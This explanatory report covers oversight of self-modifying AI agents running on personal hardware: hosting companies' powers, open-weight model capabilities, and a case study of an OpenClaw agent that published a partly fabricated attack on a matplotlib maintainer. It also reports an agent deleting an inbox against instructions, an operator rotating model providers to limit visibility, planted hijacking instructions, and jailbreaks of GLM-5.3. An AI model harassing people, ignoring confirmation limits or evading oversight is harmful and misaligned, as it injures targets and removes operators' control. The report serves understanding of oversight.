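# Oversight of self-modifying AI agents that run on users' own hardware

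## What a self-modifying agent is and what oversight a hosting company supplies

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions, such as running commands on a computer, sending email or posting online. A self-modifying agent can also make lasting changes to its own instructions, memory, tools, program code or language model. Some of these agents run on ordinary personal computers, including OpenClaw, an open-source program that appeared in November 2025 and spread quickly. According to Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, OpenClaw is most useful to people when it has access to their whole digital life, including their email, calendar, files and chat apps.

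Most of what AI companies do to control agents depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on a company's servers, so the company receives every request. Anyone can download, run and alter a model with open weights, and an agent built on one need not contact any company. How much oversight is possible therefore depends on whose machine each part of the agent is on.

### The parts of an agent

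*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, defines an agent at its simplest as a language model plus code around it, which it calls a harness. The harness writes the prompt (the text that goes to the model), reads the reply, runs any command the reply contains, feeds the result back to the model, and repeats these steps until the task is complete. Everything around the model, including files, is commonly called the scaffold.

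Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write the same idea as a pair:

Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ), where Σₜ = (pₜ, mₜ, Tₜ, gₜ)

A is the agent at time t. θ stands for the model's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. Σ is the scaffold, which consists of the written instructions p, the memory m, the tools T that the agent can call, and the control code g. The control code handles matters like scheduling and safety limits, so an agent that can rewrite it may be able to rewrite its own restrictions.

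An agent modifies itself when it writes something back into θ or Σ, where it will still be next time. The temporary state it builds up during a task, such as the conversation so far or a half-finished plan, does not count, because the agent usually drops it when the task ends. Ren and colleagues describe self-modification in two steps. A run of the agent produces a signal, such as a failed test or a proposed edit, and an update rule then commits a change. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) draws much the same boundary. A self-evolving agent may have the same components as any other agent, but it differs in which of them it can alter by itself.

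### What each change does, and who would notice

Instruction files are the easiest part of an agent to change. OpenClaw's documentation lists several, including AGENTS.md for operating instructions and SOUL.md for persona, tone and boundaries. The program pastes their text into the prompt. Suppose the operator, the person who installed and runs the agent, complains that its emails sound stiff. The agent rewrites two lines of SOUL.md, and its emails become friendlier. The operator can read the new lines in any text editor.

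An edit may not take effect immediately, though. OpenClaw inserts the files at the start of a session according to its documentation, but on every turn according to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of OpenClaw agents. In Hermes, a similar agent, an edit takes effect in the next session, as Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* explains. An operator who checks for odd behaviour straight after an edit could easily see none.

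*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out that such identity files give an agent no new abilities and only steer what the model writes. But the files also contain the agent's boundaries, so a small edit can remove a limit on something the agent could already do.

Memory changes even more easily. A Hermes user can tell the agent a fact to remember, and the agent saves it by itself. If someone mentions a nut allergy while planning a dinner, the agent takes account of it when booking a restaurant the next month. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) says that OpenClaw's memory notes are plain text as well, so an administrator can audit them without special tools. The greater difficulty is reviewing them all attentively, because notes accumulate during ordinary conversation and a false one looks like any other.

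Tools and skills widen what an agent can do. A tool is a function that the agent can call, such as a web search. In OpenClaw, a skill is a text file that describes a sequence of tool calls. If an operator asks every Friday for a summary of the week's spending, the agent might write itself a skill for fetching the bank statement and adding up the spending. The operator can see the new file, but to judge it they have to follow the steps and work out what they affect. Ren and colleagues also describe skills that act on the agent itself, for example by rewriting a prompt or patching the scaffold.

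Changes to control code are harder to spot. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, says in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw* that he made the agent aware of its own source code so that it can modify its own software when a user asks for something to change. For example, an operator might ask the agent to retry failed downloads instead of giving up. The operator would see that downloads now succeed, but would have to read the code or compare it with the old version to learn what else changed. Many people who run such agents cannot do that. A record of edits can provide some help. The Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a research group's account of its own agents, links to a dashboard of edits to the agents' files.

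Retraining changes the model's weights. An agent might collect a month of emails that its operator has corrected and train the model on them overnight. Ren and colleagues describe weight changes as slow, expensive and global, and scaffold changes as quicker, easier to reverse and more tied to their context. The operator can tell that the weights file has changed, but only testing can show what the model will now do, since no one can work that out by reading the numbers. Retraining also requires access to the weights. An agent that calls a hosted model can change them only through whatever retraining service the company chooses to offer.

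### Where the model runs

The word "local" is confusing because it is also used for agents whose model runs elsewhere. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the harness runs on the user's computer, with access to the user's files, while the model runs remotely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works this way. According to Anthropic's *Data usage* page, it "runs locally" but sends all prompts and model outputs over the network. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) call such agents hybrid and reserve "fully local" for agents whose model also runs on the operator's hardware.

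*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) found that OpenClaw can swap a hosted model for a local one without changes to the code that runs the agent. The agent keeps its memory, skills and instruction files but loses some capability, because the models that fit on a home computer are weaker than the best hosted ones.

In a third situation, a model runs on machines without their owners' knowledge. Something close to this happened in early 2026. Krebs on Security reported that an attacker compromised Cline, an AI coding assistant, and that thousands of machines received a copy of OpenClaw as a result, with full system access and without their owners' consent. The attacker was human, and the agent program spread rather than a model copying itself, but the incident shows that an agent's "operator" and the computer's owner can be different people.

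In the hybrid case, the company that hosts the model sees a lot. Anthropic's *How Claude Science works with your data*, about another app that runs on the user's computer, lists the contents of each request: the conversation so far, the contents of files the model has read, and the output of code and commands. The company also receives the text of SOUL.md if the harness pastes it into the prompt, and any edit the model proposes to SOUL.md is in the reply.

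The company does not see the file itself, so it cannot check whether the edit took place, or whether the operator or another program changed the file between requests. Anthropic acknowledges in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that it has no reliable way to group requests to its public interface into sessions, and that it cannot determine whether the financial trades its model orders ever happen. It can group requests from Claude Code into sessions, because it built that harness as well as the model.

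### A hosting company's powers

A hosting company can identify the account behind a request, log requests, run classifiers (programs that flag signs of misuse) on them, limit what people may use the model for, suspend accounts, and patch or withdraw the model.

The hosting company decides how long it keeps logs. Anthropic normally keeps commercial customers' Claude Code data for 30 days, though some organisations have an agreement under which it keeps nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* narrowed that exception on 9 June 2026, and most of those organisations must now accept 30-day retention for its most capable class of models. Anthropic made the change because some attacks can't be detected from a single request. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question in the hope that one gets through, and a classifier has to look across many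 requests to find the pattern. Retention should matter even more for a self-modifying agent, because a gradual change in its instructions would show up only in a comparison over weeks, and 30 days of logs may not go back far enough.

The same page gives an example of limiting use. Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names, Mythos and Fable, and Fable has extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology.

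Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts from January to June 2026 and 398,000 appeals, about a tenth of which succeeded. These bans cover every kind of breach, including use from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service, so they provide little evidence about agents in particular. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is more relevant. It describes operations in which investigators disrupted hacking, fraud and surveillance campaigns that used its models between December 2025 and August 2026.

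Withdrawing a model is the strongest of these powers and the one that open weights most clearly remove. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. When an April 2025 update made the hosted model GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done so with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because nobody can recall the copies. Governments can also use this power. In June 2026 Anthropic halted access to its most advanced models after the US government declared them a security risk and barred users outside the country, according to Good Morning America's *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model* (2026).

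| Power | Local agent, hosted model | Agent and model on the operator's machine | Model on machines whose owners do not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify accounts | Yes | No; a downloaded model needs no account | No; the machine's owner is a victim |
| Log requests | Yes, for a limited time | Only the operator can | No |
| Run classifiers | Yes, on text that reaches the model | Only if the operator chooses to | No |
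| Limit use | Yes | On paper, through licence terms | No |
| Suspend accounts | Yes, though the operator may switch to another model | No | No |
| Patch or withdraw the model | Yes, for everyone at once | New downloads only; old copies keep working | No |

The middle column contains so little partly because the operator controls everything that could serve as a check. A developer can publish a filter along with its open weights, but Casper and colleagues call such tools trivial to disable. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), on finding unapproved agents in companies, notes that an agent communicates with a local model over a connection that never leaves the computer. Bollinger and colleagues put the traces visible to an outsider at close to zero. The operating system does record activity, but reading those records requires privileged access to the machine.

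An open-weight model can still have a host. Many people run open models on rented servers, and whoever owns the servers then has most of the powers in the first column, whether or not they made the model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) places oversight mainly with the platforms that distribute weights or run models for customers. It also acknowledges that when someone alters a model and uploads the result, the original restrictions on use often do not carry over.

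### Four meanings of oversight

People use "oversight" to mean at least four things: seeing what an agent does, approving changes before they take effect, stopping the agent, and holding someone responsible afterwards. An agent can be subject to one of these without the others.

With a hybrid agent, the company has the requests and the operator has the files. The operator may well have the fuller record. Claude Code, for example, keeps plain-text transcripts of its sessions on the user's disk for 30 days by default, though these may go unread.

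Operators decide whether an agent needs approval for its actions, and they tend to require it less over time. Claude Code asks by default before each action. Anthropic found that newer users turned this off entirely in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share rose to over 40% by about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic reads this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed. That seems a fair reading for programming, where mistakes tend to surface when the code runs. It is less reassuring for self-modification, because a line added to a memory file breaks nothing at the time, so a user watching for trouble sees no reason to interrupt. The hosting company can't make up for this. Its model can decline to write a particular edit, but the company doesn't control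 what goes into a file on someone else's disk.

An agent running on a user's own hardware can be hard to stop. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, watched OpenClaw mass-delete messages from her inbox after she had told it to confirm before acting. Orders from her phone had no effect, and she had to run to the computer. A company that hosts the model can stop the agent more reliably by refusing its requests, because the agent cannot choose a next step without a reply from its model. But refusing requests does not undo what the agent has already done, and its modified files stay on the user's computer, where they can be used with a different model.

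Holding someone responsible for an agent's action requires linking that action to a person. A user account provides a starting point, and Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team tries to identify who is behind an operation where the evidence allows. With open weights, several parties in different countries may have altered and passed on a model before it did any harm, and Casper and colleagues expect this to make blame harder to assign. For a fully local agent, Bollinger and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Chan and colleagues, note that a report from the person affected could be the only outside record that anything happened, and that no government or company has committed to investigating such reports.

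## Open-weight models on personal computers

An agent whose model also runs on its operator's machine leaves almost no trace visible to outsiders. How much that matters depends partly on how capable such a model can be. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are about three months behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Those open-weight models are far too large for a personal computer. The models that fit are weaker, though some can already power a coding agent.

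### How far open models lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open models lag behind closed ones on an index of general capability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. On 3 December the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score of 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

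These figures grow by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the real lag longer.

The research group Epoch AI found a wider gap in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry compared models on an Epoch index of cybersecurity ability. The top open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Some scores rest on only a few tests, so differences of two or three points may mean little.

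The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, and in July 2026 its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from a range of six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish, including one 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated attacks are closer to an agent's work, but AISI treats them as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* found the gap broadly unchanged.

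A three-month lag is probably a best case. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index between January and May 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident.

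### How much memory a model needs

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the computer's memory, so the number of parameters (individual weights) largely determines what machine it needs:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often publish weights at 16 bits each. At that precision, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB, which is all the memory many laptops have. Quantisation makes the model smaller by storing each weight less precisely. At 4 bits per weight, the same model needs about 4 GB. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with about 65,000 for a 16-bit number, so the quantising program rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 levels. It usually works through the weights in small blocks and stores a scale for each block, so that the levels match the size of the weights there.

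| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | Typical machine at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | Ordinary laptop |
| 26 billion | 52 GB | 13 GB | Gaming card with 24 GB, or a well-equipped laptop |
| 117 billion (gpt-oss-120b) | 234 GB | 59 GB | Laptop with unusually large memory |
| 744 billion (GLM-5.2) | 1,488 GB | 372 GB | Specialist workstation or server |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | Server |
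| 3 trillion (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 6,000 GB | 1,500 GB | Data-centre server |

Rounding reduces a model's accuracy somewhat, and the loss grows as the number of bits falls. Developers can avoid most of this loss by preparing the model for low precision themselves. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* explains that OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, so a laptop runs the same weights as a hosted copy.

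The table leaves out working memory. Epoch AI did the fuller sum for gaming cards, the graphics processors sold to home users. It allowed 0.54 bytes per parameter for a 4-bit model, slightly more than the simple formula gives. To this it added about 6.6 GiB for the cache, where the model keeps intermediate results for the text it has read, and 2 GiB for other software. (A GiB is about 7% larger than a GB.) A card sold as having 24 GB really has about 22.4 GiB, which leaves room for roughly 27 billion parameters:

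13.6 (weights) + 6.6 (cache) + 2.0 (other software) = 22.2 GiB

For a card with 32 GB, the ceiling is about 40 billion.

An agent may have less room for its model than this. Epoch assumed about 8,000 tokens of text, where a token is a word or part of one. An agent's prompt can easily be longer because it contains instruction files, memory notes and the output of commands. Epoch estimates that the cache would grow to about 15 GiB at 20,000 tokens. By the same calculation, the 32 GB card would have room for a model of only about 25 billion parameters. There are ways to shrink the cache, but an agent that keeps adding to the files in its prompt still uses memory that could otherwise hold a larger model.

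A model's speed depends on how many parameters it uses for each token. Hugging Face gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token. At 4 bits per parameter, the computer has to read about 40 GB from memory for each token, so a laptop with Apple's M4 Max chip produces only 8 to 12 tokens a second. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has a design called a mixture of experts, which uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token, and it reaches 40 to 60 tokens a second on the same chip. All 117 billion still have to be in memory, because the model uses different ones for different tokens.

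### What runs at home

The top-ranked open-weight models are too large to run on home computers. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). The earlier Kimi K3, on which Moonshot built it, has 2.8 trillion, according to *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). At 4 bits per parameter, either model takes up at least 1,400 GB. Even GLM-5.2, about a quarter of that size, needs a specialist Nvidia workstation or a server with eight professional graphics cards, according to a 2026 talk by Ahmad Osman on the website of AI Engineer, a conference organiser.

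Most people who want one of these models will therefore rent a server or pay a hosting firm, which again lets an outside company log requests and cut off access. For now, the models with the least outside oversight are mostly the smaller ones, except at organisations that own servers and can run the larger ones themselves.

For the smaller models, Epoch AI's latest estimate, from August 2025, is that frontier performance reaches a single gaming card in 6 to 12 months. *Open-weight models*, Epoch's list of its work on the subject, includes nothing newer on consumer hardware. Epoch drew one trend line through the best scores of models that fit on such a card and another through the best scores of all models, then averaged the time between them. The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, just over 7 on two sets of exam-style questions, and 12.4 on LM Arena, where people vote for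 the better of two answers. Epoch measured from the best model of any kind, so adding Raschka's 93 days would count part of the gap twice. Epoch warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because small open models are more likely to be optimised for particular benchmarks.

None of those tests measures whether a model can run an agent, which requires choosing a sensible next command many times in a row. The evidence on that is more anecdotal. In June 2026, *Ornith-1.0* (Willison, 2026) described running a new 35-billion-parameter model on a personal machine, connected to an agent harness called Pi. The 4-bit file was 20 GB. Willison asked the agent to find particular pieces of code in a software project and judged it proficient over many tool calls. These requests were fairly easy, but a local model might not have managed them a year earlier. Osman says in the transcript on AI Engineer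 that no local model could run successfully inside Claude Code at that time. GLM-4.5 changed that in late July 2025, but even its smaller version needed at least four gaming cards, whereas one card was enough by the time of the talk.

Rising memory prices work against this trend, because AI data centres are buying so much memory that new computers with plenty of it have become more expensive in 2026. But people who already own a suitable machine can run each new model on it at no extra cost. Osman used to run Llama 2 on an RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020. The same card now runs a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that Osman rates above the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. If that is right, the memory needed for this level of ability fell by a factor of 15 in about a year and a half. One enthusiast's rating is weak evidence, but even a much smaller reduction would more than offset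 a doubling of memory prices.

Osman also predicts that a future model as capable as GLM-5.2 will fit on one 32 GB card by late 2027, and calls this conservative. That seems too strong, because under Epoch's ceiling of 40 billion parameters, the parameter count would have to fall almost 19-fold further in 18 months, a little faster than in the last reduction.

### What download counts leave out

There seems to be no reliable public count of people who run open models on their own computers. Available figures, such as monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b, measure other things. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that one hosting company processes about 40 trillion tokens a day. This shows heavy demand for open models, but those models run on the company's servers, not on users' machines.

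A model's download count can be higher than the number of computers running it, because some servers fetch the model every time they start, and many people try it once and delete it. The count can also be too low, because a company may download the model once and copy it to a thousand laptops, and people who want a 4-bit version often get it from someone other than the original developer, under a different name.

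Knowing exactly how many people use open-weight models would not be enough to work out how many run agents. The same model file can power a translation tool or an agent that reads its operator's email and rewrites its own instructions, depending on the scaffold, which the operator gets separately. Downloads of agent programs such as OpenClaw are not a count of local agents either, because an operator can connect OpenClaw to a hosted model. Counting fully local, self-modifying agents would require knowing which model and scaffold are running on the same machine and whether the agent has permission to edit its files, which usually only the operator knows.

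### Why nobody can recall a released model

Open weights are ordinary files. If the developer deletes the original from a download site, people who already have it keep their copies and can upload them elsewhere. Searching for those copies by digital fingerprint would miss many of them, because quantising or retraining a model changes the file's contents and so its fingerprint.

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

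Control gets weaker still when other developers build on a model. A company called DeepReinforce made Ornith-1.0, the model Willison tried, from Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. The licences appear to allow this. Willison could find little information about DeepReinforce, but he was still able to run an agent with its model. If Google discovered a serious flaw in Gemma 4, it could not repair the copies of Ornith already on people's disks.

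A developer has to judge a model's risks before release, when it cannot know what scaffolds people will later build. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, three months before OpenClaw appeared, so it could not have tested the model inside OpenClaw.

### The arguments for and against open weights

Privacy is the most obvious reason to run a model at home, and it matters more for an agent than for a chatbot because an agent may read its operator's messages, bank statements and medical letters. With a local model, the data can stay on the machine. This complicates oversight, because operators with ordinary motives have good reason to choose a setup that outsiders cannot monitor.

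Cost is another reason. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026), which tested four open models on gaming cards, gives a price of about $2,000 for the best card and more than $25,000 for a data-centre chip. Open models can also be cheap to run on servers. AISI calculated that one long simulated attack cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far. Cheap alternatives also put pressure on the prices of closed models.

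Competition affects access as well as price. When Anthropic halted access to its most advanced models in June 2026, customers could do nothing about it, whereas a downloaded model would have kept working. AISI lists this stability among the benefits of open weights, along with safety research that requires direct access to a model's weights. Stability could also help an operator oversee a self-modifying agent. An operator who keeps the model fixed can run the agent before and after an edit to its instructions and attribute any consistent difference to the edit. With a hosted model, the company may change the model between the two runs. Few home users are likely to make such comparisons.

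The main argument against releasing model weights is the risk of misuse. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but others have reached similar conclusions about Z.ai's models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI. Effective safeguards are often easy to train away once someone has the weights, though researchers are trying to make them more durable.

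Open-weight models could do considerable harm. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. But defenders use these models too. Axios reported that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its own systems after safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests.

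Releasing an open-weight model adds little danger if people can already download a stronger one. A model more capable than existing open ones permanently gives everyone abilities that were previously available only with a company's safeguards. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, and in cybersecurity they can spend those months finding and patching flaws. The equivalent for personal agents that rewrite their own instructions is less clear, since individual operators would have to do much of the preparation.

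## The OpenClaw agent that published an attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who had turned down its code. In a series of four blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) pieced together what happened and printed the agent's SOUL.md file after its operator released it. Several people and companies could have stopped the agent or at least made it harder to run, but it kept running for six more days.

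### How OpenClaw stores its character and memory

OpenClaw is free to install, and users can send it instructions through messaging apps such as Telegram. Its central program, the Gateway, runs on the user's device. As Tech Policy Press' *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated* explains, the Gateway manages connections to services like email, stores the agent's memory and the user's preferences, and sends the relevant parts to the user's chosen model. If someone asks for a restaurant booking, the Gateway might send the model their free evenings and dietary needs. Users can switch to another company's model with a one-line command.

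OpenClaw's default SOUL.md contains the line "This file is yours to evolve", which Shambaugh quotes, and an instruction for the agent to update the file as it learns who it is. A changed SOUL.md therefore doesn't show that anything has gone wrong.

The changes an agent makes to itself can be small. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, a user describes looking through an OpenClaw agent's files. The agent had written down how the user makes decisions, though the user had never told it this. But SOUL.md was still mostly the default text, with a short added section on things the agent had learned.

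According to Leonis Newsletter's *OpenClaw (aka Clawdbot) and the AI Threshold Effect*, the agent also has instructions to summarise and update its memory notes and daily journals, and it works from summaries of earlier sessions instead of full transcripts. This saves space, but a summary can leave out important details.

An OpenClaw agent can use skills written by strangers. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* reports that people had published over 13,700 skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public skill library, and that an agent can search the library and install skills itself. An operator who reads SOUL.md every week could still miss new instructions that arrive this way. A comment on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, quotes a finding by Cisco's security researchers that one third-party skill was sending data out without the user's knowledge.

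### The closed request and the attack

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. An account called crabby-rathbun sent the project a pull request (a proposed code change) on GitHub for a minor speed improvement. Willison noticed a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji in the account's profile, which suggested that it belonged to an OpenClaw agent, since OpenClaw has a lobster theme.

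Shambaugh closed the request. Low-quality AI submissions had been taking up volunteers' time, so matplotlib required new code to have a human behind it who could show that they understood it. Shambaugh had also written up this task for beginners to learn from, and had spent longer describing it than it would have taken to do. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth adding.

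The agent replied with a link to a post on its own blog, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It had looked through Shambaugh's past contributions and searched the internet for personal information about him. In the post, which was about 1,100 words long, the agent accused him of hypocrisy and prejudice and claimed that he had closed the request because he felt threatened by AI. Some details were made up. A second post listed lessons from the episode, including "Research is weaponizable". The agent then apologised in the GitHub discussion and on its blog, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept sending code to other projects.

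All of this happened during 59 hours of continuous activity, from the evening of Tuesday 10 February to the morning of Friday 13 February. The agent published the attack about eight hours in.

Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then published an article containing AI-invented quotes from him, which it later withdrew. Shambaugh thinks he was better prepared than most people would have been, because he already knew how OpenClaw worked, had removed his personal details from data brokers' sites, and had time to publish a reply quickly. Shutting down the agent afterwards would not have erased the claims that people had already read and repeated.

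About six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that they apologised to Shambaugh "if" the experiment had harmed him. At Shambaugh's request, the operator announced that the agent would stop on 17 February.

### What the operator disclosed

The operator described the agent, MJ Rathbun, as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They told it to find and fix bugs, submit the fixes, and schedule its own reminders to check GitHub for replies. They also told it to blog often so they could read about its work instead of getting messages.

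The agent did sometimes report a comment on its work, which gave the operator a chance to decide what it should do, but the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before it was published. (One line of their statement, as Shambaugh reproduces it, reads "I did tell it what to say", but they probably left out a "not", since the line comes between denials.) When the agent told them that people were reacting badly, they replied only that it should act more professionally.

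When Shambaugh asked which model the agent ran on, the operator answered that they had switched between several models from several providers so that no one company could see everything it was doing. This suggests the models were hosted. If so, MJ Rathbun was a hybrid agent, and the providers were receiving its requests the whole time.

The rest of the agent may not have run on the operator's own hardware either. The operator described a sandboxed virtual machine, which is a simulated computer kept apart from the rest of the system. But in a closing notice quoted on Hacker News, they promised to delete the agent's "VM/VPS", and a VPS is a rented server. If the agent was on one, the company that owned the server could have switched it off too.

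The SOUL.md file that the operator released opens by calling the agent important and a "scientific programming God". It contains instructions to have strong opinions, push back when necessary and support free speech, along with the rule "Don't be an asshole". Nothing in it directs the agent to attack anyone. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, since getting a model to misbehave often takes elaborate tricks to bypass its safeguards, and he found none here.

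Nobody has established which lines of the file the agent wrote. The operator, as quoted on Hacker News, could not say which model had introduced or changed "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". They assumed the file had changed after they connected the agent to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. But the free-speech line misspells "amendment", and the opening has "Your" instead of "You're". Language models rarely make such mistakes, so a person probably typed those words, even though the operator couldn't account for the free-speech line. The agent may also have copied the misspelling from somebody's post. Shambaugh thinks many of the other lines read like AI writing.

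The agent's own account doesn't establish who wrote SOUL.md. It said of the file, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." A dated copy saved after each change would have settled the question. Programmers routinely keep such histories, and MJ Rathbun was already recording its changes to other people's code this way.

### How much the agent did on its own

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without anyone's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person posing as an agent was responsible. These figures are his personal judgement, and he had no logs of the operator's input or the models' output.

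Part of his case is that the agent researched him and produced two posts of around 1,000 words each faster than a person could have, which is good evidence that software wrote the text. He also points to the 59 hours of activity at regular intervals, day and night. Sceptics on Hacker News replied that this doesn't rule out human involvement, and they seem to be right, because a single message telling the agent to write about the rejection would have left the same pattern.

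What happened afterwards is more persuasive evidence that the operator was not trying to provoke people. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, and the attack stayed up after the apology, as if nobody was looking after the site. However, the operator is anonymous, could have sent the agent messages at any time, and may have invented the whole account. Someone also launched a cryptocurrency named RATHBUN within two hours of the story spreading, so people could have profited from the publicity, although Shambaugh suspects unrelated opportunists launched it.

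Even if the agent acted alone, its edits to SOUL.md may not have contributed to the attack. Shambaugh's 75% estimate covers both an operator who wrote a combative file and an agent that made its own file combative over time. He thinks the truth is probably somewhere between the two and doesn't give them separate odds. Before the file was released, he also described how something close to the default version might produce the same result, because the default already includes instructions to have opinions and be resourceful. Someone could test this by running the same model with each file, rejecting its code many times, and comparing what it writes. But they would need to know which model MJ Rathbun was using.

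Shambaugh argues that it matters less than people think whether the operator wanted the attack or it grew out of the agent's own edits, because harassment by agents now takes little effort and is hard to trace in either case. That is true for the targets, but the difference matters for oversight. Reviewing changes to SOUL.md could prevent an attack that grew out of the agent's own edits, but it wouldn't stop an operator who wanted the attack.

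### Who could have seen, stopped or traced the agent

If the models were hosted, the company whose model wrote the attack had its text and probably that of SOUL.md. The model could have refused. Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such things when used through their own websites, but a commenter on his post pointed out that an operator could have asked for an emotional argument against discrimination, which sounds harmless.

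The company could also have suspended the operator's account, but this would have been a small inconvenience because the operator was already moving between providers. Users have also switched models for more ordinary reasons. After Anthropic stopped covering OpenClaw under its normal subscriptions in April 2026, a user writing on DEV Community moved to OpenAI's GPT 5.4. Shambaugh wrote at first that no central actor could shut down agents like this one. If all the models were hosted, the providers could have shut this agent down together, but only if they had known that they were all serving it.

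GitHub was probably in a better position to intervene than any model company. The agent used GitHub's command-line tool for its code, comments and blog, so all its public activity went through one website. GitHub could have suspended the account, which would have cut the agent off from the projects it was bothering, although the program would have kept running. One commenter on Hacker News thought GitHub could also identify the operator if ordered to, but that would depend on the details the operator gave when signing up. Shambaugh asked GitHub to leave the account in place as a public record. Deleting all of an agent's posts would also delete much of the evidence about it.

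Shambaugh could do very little. He could close the request and the project could block the account, but neither would take down the blog post. He could reach the operator only by appealing to them in public. Using a method from a reader, Robert Lehmann, he worked out when the account had been active, but this didn't reveal whose it was. He later found clues to the operator's location but kept them to himself because he didn't want to start a witch hunt.

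According to comments under Shambaugh's third post, other people tried to interfere with the agent by covering its GitHub pages with instructions meant to hijack it and a test phrase that makes Anthropic's models refuse to continue. The phrase would not have worked if the agent had switched to another company's model. It may have hindered Shambaugh instead. Some of the chatbots he asked to research the case stopped partway through, and the commenters thought the phrase was the likely reason.

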